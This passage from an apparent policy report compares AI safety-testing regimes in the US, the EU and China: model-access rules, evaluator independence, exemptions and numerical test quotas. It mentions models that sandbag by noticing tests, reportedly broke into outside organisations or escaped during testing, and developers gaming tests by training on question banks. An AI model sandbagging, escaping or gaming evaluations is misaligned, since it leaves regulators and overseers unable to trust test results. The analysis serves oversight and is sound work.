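Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. Less than two weeks earlier he had postponed a signing ceremony because of his concerns about a similar policy, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* attributes the postponement to industry pressure, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser. The signed version gives the government 30 days with each model, down from 90 in the May draft.

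*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) directs several agencies to develop a classified set of benchmarks for "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to a model that does, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

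The order's 30 days come before the developer releases the model to those partners, which may happen before the public release. Press reports often describe the access as lasting up to 30 days before public release.

The scope is narrower than that of the 2023 order, because the benchmarks cover hacking but not biological weapons. Under the 2023 order, a company could calculate whether it had crossed the threshold, but now it has to ask the government.

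The White House said the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Only the benchmarks and the threshold are classified, but an official told Axios that the government did not have to "broadcast" the framework just because it was unclassified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

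Most of what is known about the rulebook comes from unnamed people. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but that it does not clearly define either condition, according to a person familiar with the briefing. Companies should submit versions as close to launch as possible. Officials from several agencies review them in secure facilities that log all access, and the company's own staff may face limits on using the model during the review. Those limits would address a risk that most proposals miss, that of a company using a powerful model internally for months before releasing it.

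Models with downloadable weights seem to fall outside the framework. If so, it does not cover the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA's double role. The agency's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, and no outsider can catch a mistake. The federation proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. This would keep the benchmarks secret while letting a second group of experts disagree, which seems worth some delay.

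### What a company gives up by refusing

On paper, a company that refuses the voluntary tests gives up very little. The order sets no penalty for refusing and rules out using its testing provisions to create a mandatory licence. The company does lose the chance to help choose the trusted partners and to learn early how the government rates its model.

The government has other ways to apply pressure. In June 2026 it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect took both models off the market until the company had worked with officials to strengthen their security (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The White House also publicly urged Meta to submit its models for review (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). Companies deciding whether to volunteer will have both episodes in mind. Adam Thierer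 of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime".

Taking part also has drawbacks. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to face probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-team results, and warns that a government store of these details would attract attackers. It also notes that the scheme has gaps if major developers decline, if the criteria are narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

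At the end of September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed another voluntary commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

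### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a law requiring the leading developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. He opposes a general pause, but under his proposal the government could block a dangerous training run, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

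He reasons that the size of the risk depends on choices, such as how carefully a company tests its safeguards and whether it holds a model back when something looks wrong. In an earlier essay, he warned that commercial pressure can produce a race to the bottom. A company that tests slowly loses customers to faster rivals, and a rule that binds every leading developer removes that disadvantage.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies bending regulation to serve their own interests. He had explained the charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that suited it and blamed it for state laws that he said were harming startups. The economic argument is plausible, because much of the cost of outside testing is the same for large and small companies, and large ones can bear it more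 easily.

Some people who favour regulation are also suspicious of Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him about the race to the bottom, but observes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Unlike Sacks, who objects to the regulation, Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself.

Rules that companies discuss in private are also open to capture. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, warned Trump that a framework shared only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench their models. Sacks has his own interests too, because venture capitalists like him invest in the kind of startups that testing rules might burden.

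A rule can be good even if a company has an interest in it. Amodei's plan covers only the leading developers, which should spare most startups, but it could still slow a challenger close to catching up. The effect would depend largely on the size threshold for the duties, who chooses and pays the evaluators, and whether a newcomer could get an evaluation as quickly as Anthropic could.

Congress has several proposals to work from. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026 that covers transparency, risk assessment and security testing. The law firm Pillsbury, apparently describing the same draft, calls it bipartisan and reports that it would temporarily override certain state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, also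 bipartisan, would place oversight under civilian control. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, argues that the public can see and question a civilian agency's work much more easily than that of the national security agencies.

None of these had become law by early December 2026. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then would have to be reintroduced.

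## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union made adversarial testing a legal duty in the same years that the US government revoked one testing order and wrote another. The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. A single clause in the Act sets out the duty, and a long voluntary code describes one way to comply with it.

### A clause of law and a chapter of practice

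Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce systemic risks. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text in *Article 55*.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* includes the Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on a model. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model that helps thousands of criminals shut down hospital networks would meet this definition, but a chatbot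 that miscalculates one customer's refund would not, because the harm doesn't spread.

The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2023 US executive order. A developer can contest the presumption.

Article 55 does not specify whom a company should hire, for how long, or what it should show them. The code of practice fills in those details. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, and the one on safety and security concerns only the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute hosts a full copy of that chapter, titled *Safety & Security Chapter*.

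Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with Article 55 either way. A signatory can show compliance by following the code, which the Commission has confirmed as adequate. *Article 55* requires a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard to show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

The chapter lists four systemic risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not track manipulation, so the code can require tests that a company's own policy does not.

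### What counts as a proper test

The chapter lists red-teaming as one example of an evaluation method, alongside benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps a human. A signatory could in principle choose other methods. But every evaluation programme must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and must test whether safeguards withstand attacks, such as jailbreaking or further training to remove them. A company probably could not do both without some form of red-teaming.

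Appendix 3 requires evaluations to have internal validity, meaning that the result is accurate within the test. OpenAI's protein test lacked this because some versions of Astra read the number of correct answers off a label. Evaluations also need external validity, meaning that the result is informative about behaviour outside the test, and other people must be able to reproduce them with the same data, code and conditions.

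The appendix requires testers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques and to reduce the risk that a model notices the test and underperforms on purpose. Testers must at least match the skill of the attackers in the risk scenario, and they must test the model the way people will use it. For example, a test that treats the model as a chatbot does not comply if customers will run it for hours as an agent with a browser.

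Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Members can qualify through a doctorate, a published and widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field, though this list is only indicative. A former fraud investigator with no degree could therefore join a team that studies online manipulation, provided her colleagues know how to test models.

The teams also need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can fix the bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. According to the appendix, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and methods. OpenAI's outside testers had less time. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and SecureBio had fifteen working days with GPT-6.2 Astra.

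Developers must record all this in a Model Report and send it by the time of release to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report covers every relevant result, the elicitation methods, and the access and resources each team received. It must also contain at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples may be enough to show that a test was badly built, but not to reveal a rare failure.

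### The duty to bring in outsiders, and its two exits

Besides running its own tests, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. "Independent" means having no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and reaching conclusions free from its control.

This definition is stricter than some current practice, though it is unclear by how much. SecureBio asks some developers to cover its costs. One such payment hardly makes an evaluator dependent, but a small evaluator that gets most of its income from two laboratories may well be. OpenAI's right to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol also fits poorly with the chapter's expectation that evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. OpenAI could reply that the chapter also protects confidential information.

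The duty continues after release, when signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. An evaluator relying on the AEF-1 standard can only ask for such terms, but a signatory has committed to offering them.

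There are two exemptions from outside testing before release. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Suppose a developer releases a large model in March after a full assessment, and in June wants to sell a smaller, cheaper version. It can skip the outside evaluators if three conditions hold:

- It foresees no materially different way for the small model to cause the harm in question.
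- The small model scores no higher than the large one on benchmarks of general and risk-specific ability, apart from negligible differences.
- It knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

The developer has to check these conditions separately for each risk. If it gives the small model control of a browser and a payment account, the exemption may no longer apply to cyberattacks but still apply to biological weapons. If a model qualifies, its developer also doesn't have to provide free access after release.

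The exemption makes sense for small updates, since retesting each one would take up the time of scarce evaluators. Its weak point is the word "known" in the third condition. SecureBio found the DNA-screening fault in GPT-6.2 Astra only by switching off the classifiers. That model was a new flagship and would probably not have qualified for the exemption, but a cheaper model could have the same kind of fault, and a benchmark of abilities would not show it. Outside evaluators may also never have tested the reference model. Any model on the market before the code's publication can serve as the reference if the developer knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

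The second exemption applies when a developer searches early but fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. Suppose a company needs an outside test of whether its model could manipulate voters. It keeps a public call open for 20 business days, the period the appendix gives as an example. The two applicants are a university group that knows the research on persuasion but has never evaluated a model, and a consultancy that cannot store the model's data securely. The company may then rely on its own tests alone. It must treat the lack of an outside view as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and must justify using the exemption in the Model Report.

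A third applicant might be fully qualified but unable to start until a month after the planned launch. The developer could claim the exemption even though it chose the launch date, because the exemption covers a failure to *appoint* an evaluator, which is broader than a failure to find one. The AI Office would have some grounds to object, since the rules require an early search. But a company that wanted to avoid outsiders could still offer terms that no good evaluator would accept.

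These exemptions were drafted over nine months and several rounds, with comments from developers, civil society and independent experts. The chairs mention "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but do not say which side asked for what. Readers can guess from who benefits under the final text. Developers gain from the exemptions and the confidentiality clauses, and outside researchers gain from the free access and the ban on retaliation. Small companies may ask the AI Office for help finding and equipping evaluators.

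### How much access is appropriate

The appendix requires "adequate" access to the model, including access to its internal workings "as appropriate". The chapter's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. The definition doesn't say when each of these increasingly ambitious standards applies, so a company offering only a chat window and a company offering the model's full internals could both claim to comply.

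Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, tried to give the word a practical definition. They distinguished between access to the model, information about it, and time, and proposed three levels, one for each standard in the glossary.

| | Level 1: best practice | Level 2: state of the art | Level 3: more innovative |
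|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Inputs and outputs, chain of thought, a version without refusals, classifiers on or off | Also further training on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks words, word probabilities, classifier responses | Also the model's internal signals, custom training goals, direct access to the classifiers |
| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, safeguards and their measured performance | Also detailed descriptions of the developer's own tests, and the model's settings in use | Also the contents of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts |
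| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates, low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step-changes, where release depends on the result |

The level of access affects which dangers a tester can find. A tester with black-box access can estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer only by asking many times. A tester who can see the probability of each word can take a particular harmful answer and multiply the probabilities of its words to get the chance of that exact answer. This is only a lower limit on the chance of the harm, because the same harm can come in many other wordings, but it can reveal a danger that sampling would almost certainly miss.

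Deeper access creates risks. Word probabilities can let an outsider work out parts of a model's design, and an evaluator's notes on how to defeat its classifiers would be valuable to a criminal. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements, and that they could provide Level 2 access today. When Charnock and colleagues wrote, nobody had publicly tried Level 3 access on a closed commercial model.

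Charnock and colleagues' scheme fits the code imperfectly. They describe Level 1 as both the minimum the code requires and current best practice, which the code's glossary defines by what developers accept among themselves. Yet they also report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, and the code specified twenty days before that was anyone's usual practice. Level 1 may also fall short of the code's requirements. The appendix requires state-of-the-art elicitation from outside evaluators as well as internal ones and mentions further training as a way to achieve it, but the scheme only includes further training from Level 2.

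They acknowledge that they worked from public information and that others may read the code differently. Even so, a regulator can use the levels as a benchmark. SecureBio could switch off GPT-6.2 Astra's classifiers, which is Level 1 access. The private firms that attacked GPT-6 Astra could see which safeguard had stopped them, which is closer to Level 2. Neither SecureBio nor Apollo had as much time as Level 1 calls for.

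### Who has signed, and what the AI Office has done

In August 2026, the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers red-teaming. Meta had not signed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the list. Article 55 still binds any of these companies that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU.

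Only the AI Office has the authority to enforce these rules (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). For the first year it could only talk to companies. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the office, can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A Commission spokesman said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

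Amendments to the Act did not change this timetable. The Digital Omnibus, a law of 8 July 2026, changed the dates for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category defined by particular uses of AI. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most such systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. One older transition period remains for general-purpose models. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These include OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the code's chairs had named as examples of the models they had in mind.

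Within weeks of gaining its new powers, the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and reports extra questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The requests have legal force, and under the European Commission's *Article 91* each must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

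In October, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the AI Office's requests for information covered "external evaluation", among other subjects. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient after their models broke into outside organisations during the summer. These accounts report no enforcement steps beyond requests for information, the mildest of the office's powers.

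Lawyers disagree about how far the stronger powers reach. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. Article 55 helps the Commission because it refers to risks from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. A company could answer that the law does not apply to a model it has never offered in the EU.

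Staffing may limit the office more than the law does. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people on the eve of enforcement, and that the office and its contractors had struggled to get access to some leading models. The code's chairs had backed a call for 100 people in the safety unit. The office can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a new scientific adviser from Oxford, Alessandro Abate, but they do not replace staff who can run a three-week evaluation.

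### A standard that moves

The phrase "state of the art" allows the EU's testing standard to rise without a change in the law. The glossary defines it as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. In 2025 a company might have met this standard by having experts question a chatbot. By late 2026, after OpenAI's browser test of Astra, the same questions would be a poor defence for a similar model, even under the same wording.

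The chapter requires developers to keep their assessments current. A developer must update its Model Report when new developments "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods" or otherwise cast doubt on its earlier assessment. It must also send a fresh report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The code also recognises alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently, and companies can use them without waiting for permission.

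Article 55 requires protocols that are both "standardised" and "state of the art", and these requirements conflict. A protocol becomes standard after many people have agreed on it, and by then leading researchers have usually moved on to newer methods. The code mostly gives priority to the state of the art, which leaves developers unsure how recent their methods must be. A company may finish its tests in February and see a rival publish a much stronger attack in March, a week before launch. The code allows "a reasonable amount of time" to update a report, but the company has to guess what the AI Office will consider reasonable.

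Secret methods make it harder for a company to guess what the state of the art is, because it can hardly match a rival's technique it has never heard of. The AI Office receives Model Reports from every signatory, normally without redactions, and must keep their trade secrets confidential. It could come to know the state of the art better than any single company, and then have to judge a company against methods it is not allowed to describe to it.

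To fine a developer for outdated testing, the AI Office would have to show what the state of the art was on a given date, in a case against a company that employs some of the people who define it. The chairs complained that at the office "it is nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier, and asked for a unit to do so. They also asked for a review of the chapter about every two years and for ongoing guidance in between. One provision already helps the office by requiring signatories to justify, on request, why they relied on a particular practice as the state of the art, so they have to explain their choice first.

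A standard that changes over time suits methods of attack and elicitation, which change within months. It suits testing time and basic access less well, because an evaluator needs weeks to learn a new model whatever the methods, and a developer planning a launch needs to know how many weeks to allow. The figure of 20 business days is the closest the appendix comes to a rule that both sides can check, but the appendix gives it only as an example.

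## China's numerical test standard

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, sets out how many test questions a developer should write, how many should cover each kind of harm, how many to ask, and what share of the answers must be acceptable. It comes closer to prescribing a method than either the American orders or the EU's code. The EU's code gives 20 business days of testing as an example and leaves most other quantities to the developer.

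### A recommendation that firms can hardly ignore

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) is a recommended standard, as the "T" in its number indicates, so it is not binding by itself. Most of its numerical values appear in an appendix of assessment methods "for reference". The main text sets only one pass mark for a model's answers, requiring at least 90% to be acceptable.

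The standard matters because of a separate, binding rule. Since 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI have required any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this covers almost every chatbot and image generator open to the public. The standard's introduction lists supporting this filing among its purposes.

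The filing process is more demanding than its name suggests, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Bit Wise spoke in 2024 to lawyers who had guided companies through the process. A company submits its own safety assessment, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions, and gives officials accounts for trying the model before launch. If officials are dissatisfied with the results, the company retrains the model and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds. The lawyers contradicted one another on some points, and the procedure kept changing, but Bit Wise concludes that the regulator can keep a service offline until it is satisfied. A company that ignored the standard would break no law, but its filing to the CAC would lack the documents that officials expect.

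### The 31 risks

The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups. The first group has eight types of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism and pornography. The second has nine types of discrimination. The other fourteen types cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

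Some items on this list would be familiar to safety teams anywhere, but others are political censorship. A chatbot could fail the test for accurately describing the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Euronews (2024), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that CAC officials test models on political topics and on President Xi Jinping, and that popular Chinese chatbots decline questions about the 1989 protests. A better overall score may therefore mean that a model is less likely to encourage self-harm or that it censors more thoroughly.

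The standard has no separate types for biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, all of which the EU code requires every signatory to examine. A regulator could probably fit some of them under "endangering national security", but a developer could fill its quota of questions for that type without asking about any of them.

### The questions and the pass marks

The developer writes the questions itself. Its main question bank must have at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 for each of the seventeen types in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other fourteen. The bank must cover every language and medium the service offers, and the developer must update it at least once a month.

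Two smaller banks test refusals. One has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, including at least 20 for each type of political or discrimination question. The other has at least 500 that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnicity, gender and health. A model that refused every question mentioning China would do well on the first bank but fail the second.

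| Test | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable | 100 in each check |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 |

These tests are easy to confuse. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025) combines the first two, but the 95% threshold applies only to the separate refusal question bank. A model can pass the main test by giving harmless answers.

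The 90% mark, which looks low for a product with millions of users, applies to the model alone, because the standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output before any other processing. A Chinese chatbot usually also has keyword lists and classifiers around the model. Testing the model without them is good practice, as the DNA-screening fault in GPT-6.2 Astra showed.

### What 20 questions can miss

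The sample is large enough to estimate the overall score. If 90% of a model's answers are acceptable, a random sample of 1,000 questions will usually give a result within two percentage points of that. The sample provides much weaker evidence about any single type of harm.

Suppose a model gives bad answers to 5% of questions that invite it to invade someone's privacy. The chance that it answers 20 such questions without a failure is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With 50 questions, the chance falls to 0.95^50, or about 8%. But a developer does not have to ask every question in its bank. If it draws 1,000 at random from a bank of 2,000, it will skip about half of the privacy questions and be more likely to miss the problem.

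| Questions on one type in the bank | Chance of no failure if the developer asks them all | Chance if it draws 1,000 of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 60% |
| 50 | 8% | 28% |
| 64 | 4% | 20% |

The last row shows the result of dividing 2,000 questions evenly among the 31 types. A bank that size is big enough to catch most problems this common if the developer asks every question. But the minimums account for only 1,130 of the questions, and the developer can assign the other 870 to any types, including those its model handles best.

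The test may expose a failure without changing the result, because no question type has its own pass mark. If the bank has twenty privacy questions, or 1% of the total, a model that got them all wrong would lose about one percentage point. A model could even get every question wrong on nine of the fourteen types with the lower minimum, answer everything else well, and still pass the manual check about 95% of the time. It would have 180 bad answers in the bank, and about 90 of them would be in the sample, below the limit of 100.

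The refusal test has the same gap. A model that answered all 20 questions on promoting terrorism and refused the other 480 would usually pass, since about 12 of the 20 would be sampled and the limit is 15. A separate pass mark for each type would close the gap but require more questions, because with 20, one unlucky answer changes the score by five percentage points.

In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer of the 2024 draft, Bit Wise notes that the draft's question-and-answer tests involve no real red-teaming. In Bit Wise's invented example, a chatbot refuses to discuss Tiananmen but describes the shootings when the user asks, for academic purposes, which "false narratives" foreign media spread. Bit Wise adds that real Chinese chatbots do not fall for such a simple trick and that many close the conversation after a refusal. The explainer also mentions a separate Chinese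 standard that covers adversarial attacks on machine learning.

### Training on the test bank

A developer can also pass by training the model on the test questions. One way the standard suggests to make a model safer is to build a "safety risk test question bank", use it to optimise the model, and then test again. The appendix instructs assessors to look for records of this work. The bank for the scored test has a different name, but no rule in the standard keeps its questions out of training.

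A hypothetical model gives bad answers to 15% of the 2,000 questions in the bank and to 15% of similar questions from the public. It scores 85% and fails. The developer then trains it on good answers to the 300 questions it got wrong. In the worst case, the model memorizes 240 of those answers and learns nothing else. It now gets 60 questions wrong and scores 97%, but it still gives bad answers to 15% of the public's questions, because they are worded differently.

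Once a model has been trained on the test questions, its score no longer shows how much it has improved. Such training usually helps the model with similar questions too, and it would be perverse to forbid developers to fix the faults they find. But a developer could measure the improvement by keeping some questions out of training. If the model scored 97% on the questions it had trained on and 86% on the others, most of the gain would be memorisation. SecureBio forbids developers to train on its tests for this reason, but the Chinese standard doesn't require them to keep any test questions out of training.

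The monthly updates help only a little. The standard does not specify how many questions must change, and the developer that writes the new questions also trains the model. Developers may hire an outside agency to run the tests, but industry insiders told Bit Wise in 2024 that almost nobody had. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that 9to5Mac summarises, companies do pay specialised agencies to prepare them for the test, much as tutors prepare students for an exam.

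Chinese developers face both a known test and the regulator's own test, whose questions are secret. The regulator's test is a better check because developers cannot memorise the answers in advance, as they can with the known one. But they have to guess what officials want. One company told the *Financial Times* that its model had failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed after some guesswork, Euronews reported.

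### Two years of drafting and the same numbers

TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* on 11 October 2023. It issued the finished version under the same title on 29 February 2024, as a technical document. SESEC's *China's Latest Progress on National Standards for Generative AI Security* describes a meeting in April 2024 at which the committee's staff recruited companies for pilot trials. In May 2024, TC260 turned the technical document into a draft national standard, again with the same title. A national standard has a higher status than a technical document. China issued the final standard on 25 April 2025, and it took effect six months later.

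| | October 2023 draft | February 2024 document | May 2024 draft | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main bank | 2,000 questions | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Pass marks | 90%, 95%, 5% | 90%, 95%, 5% | 90%, 95%, 5% | 90%, 95%, 5% |
| Monthly updates | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Place of the test methods | Main text | Main text | Appendix for reference | Appendix for reference, with the 90% mark also in the main text |
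| Checks on answers | By people, keywords and classifiers | The same three | The same three | By people and by software |
| Must use a foundation model already filed in China | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Caution about deception, self-replication and weapons | No | Yes | No | No |

The numbers in the first two rows stayed the same for two years, while the leading models went from chatbots to agents that can work alone for hours. Most of the changes affected how binding the methods were and what lay outside the tests. The February 2024 document contained a passage instructing developers to be cautious about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help create biological weapons. It had no test attached, and the committee dropped it within three months.

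The same revision removed two useful provisions from the February document. One let a developer use a different measure if it proved that the measure had the same safety effect. The other required at least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, to sign an in-house assessment. Since the final standard's methods are only for reference, a developer may still be able to argue for an alternative, but it no longer has a stated procedure for doing so.

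The final text lists Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek among the drafting organisations, alongside universities and state bodies. The companies' involvement may explain why the tests are practical to run, and perhaps also why the developer writes the questions.

### The case for fixed numbers

The standard makes clear what a developer has to do. The developer can count its test questions and see whether it has enough, whereas a signatory to the EU code has to guess what officials will consider the state of the art. This clarity is very useful to a small company without a legal department.

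The minimum tests are also cheap. Under the reference methods, people check at least 1,000 answers from the main bank and 300 from each of the two refusal banks. At two minutes an answer, that is about 53 hours of work, plus the time to write 3,000 questions. One measured part of the search for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra used about 200,000 GPU-hours. The two exercises have different aims, but a start-up offering a homework helper could afford only the minimum tests.

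A fixed list also covers subjects that a red team might forget, such as discrimination. In China every developer has to write at least 50 questions each on discrimination by region, by occupation and by health. The cap on refusals is also a good idea, and any regulator could adopt it without the censorship.

The standard gives companies the same pass marks, but they write their own questions, so they cannot usefully compare their scores. A company that scores 92% may have written harder questions than one that scores 95%. A shared question bank would solve this but would make memorisation easier. Monthly updates keep the questions current, for instance when a new scandal becomes a forbidden subject, but new questions in the same format will not show what an agent does with a browser.

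Companies may also have to do more than the written minimums require. According to Bit Wise, NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, advises developers to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97%, because provincial regulators often want more than the standard requires. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that gives figures of 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model should refuse. About half of the questions to refuse concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. If those figures are typical, the standard is much less clear and more expensive to meet than its text suggests.

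### Effects on Chinese developers

The tests have not stopped companies from entering the market. The CAC had registered 64 services by December 2023 and 302 a year later, as Cui (2025) reported in *China Daily*, and 796 by the end of February 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. But the CAC publishes only successful filings, and companies adjust their models and try again after doing badly, so the totals leave out delays and developers who gave up. The totals also don't show the separate effect of the 2025 standard, because most of its numerical requirements were already in use.

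Filing typically takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*. OpenAI released a more capable model only eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so a five-month wait could use up most of a Chinese model's time at the frontier. The system does not count updates to models already on file, which may reduce the effect. In August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to simplify filing and cut its costs, so the regulator evidently took the complaints seriously.

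The standard's rules on training data may burden developers more than its question banks do. Developers must filter all their training data. In an April 2024 article that Bit Wise quotes, Alibaba asked for looser control of this data and suggested placing more of the restrictions on outputs instead. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing the data's sources and protecting intellectual property were hard to enforce. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, also doubts whether officials can enforce its stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

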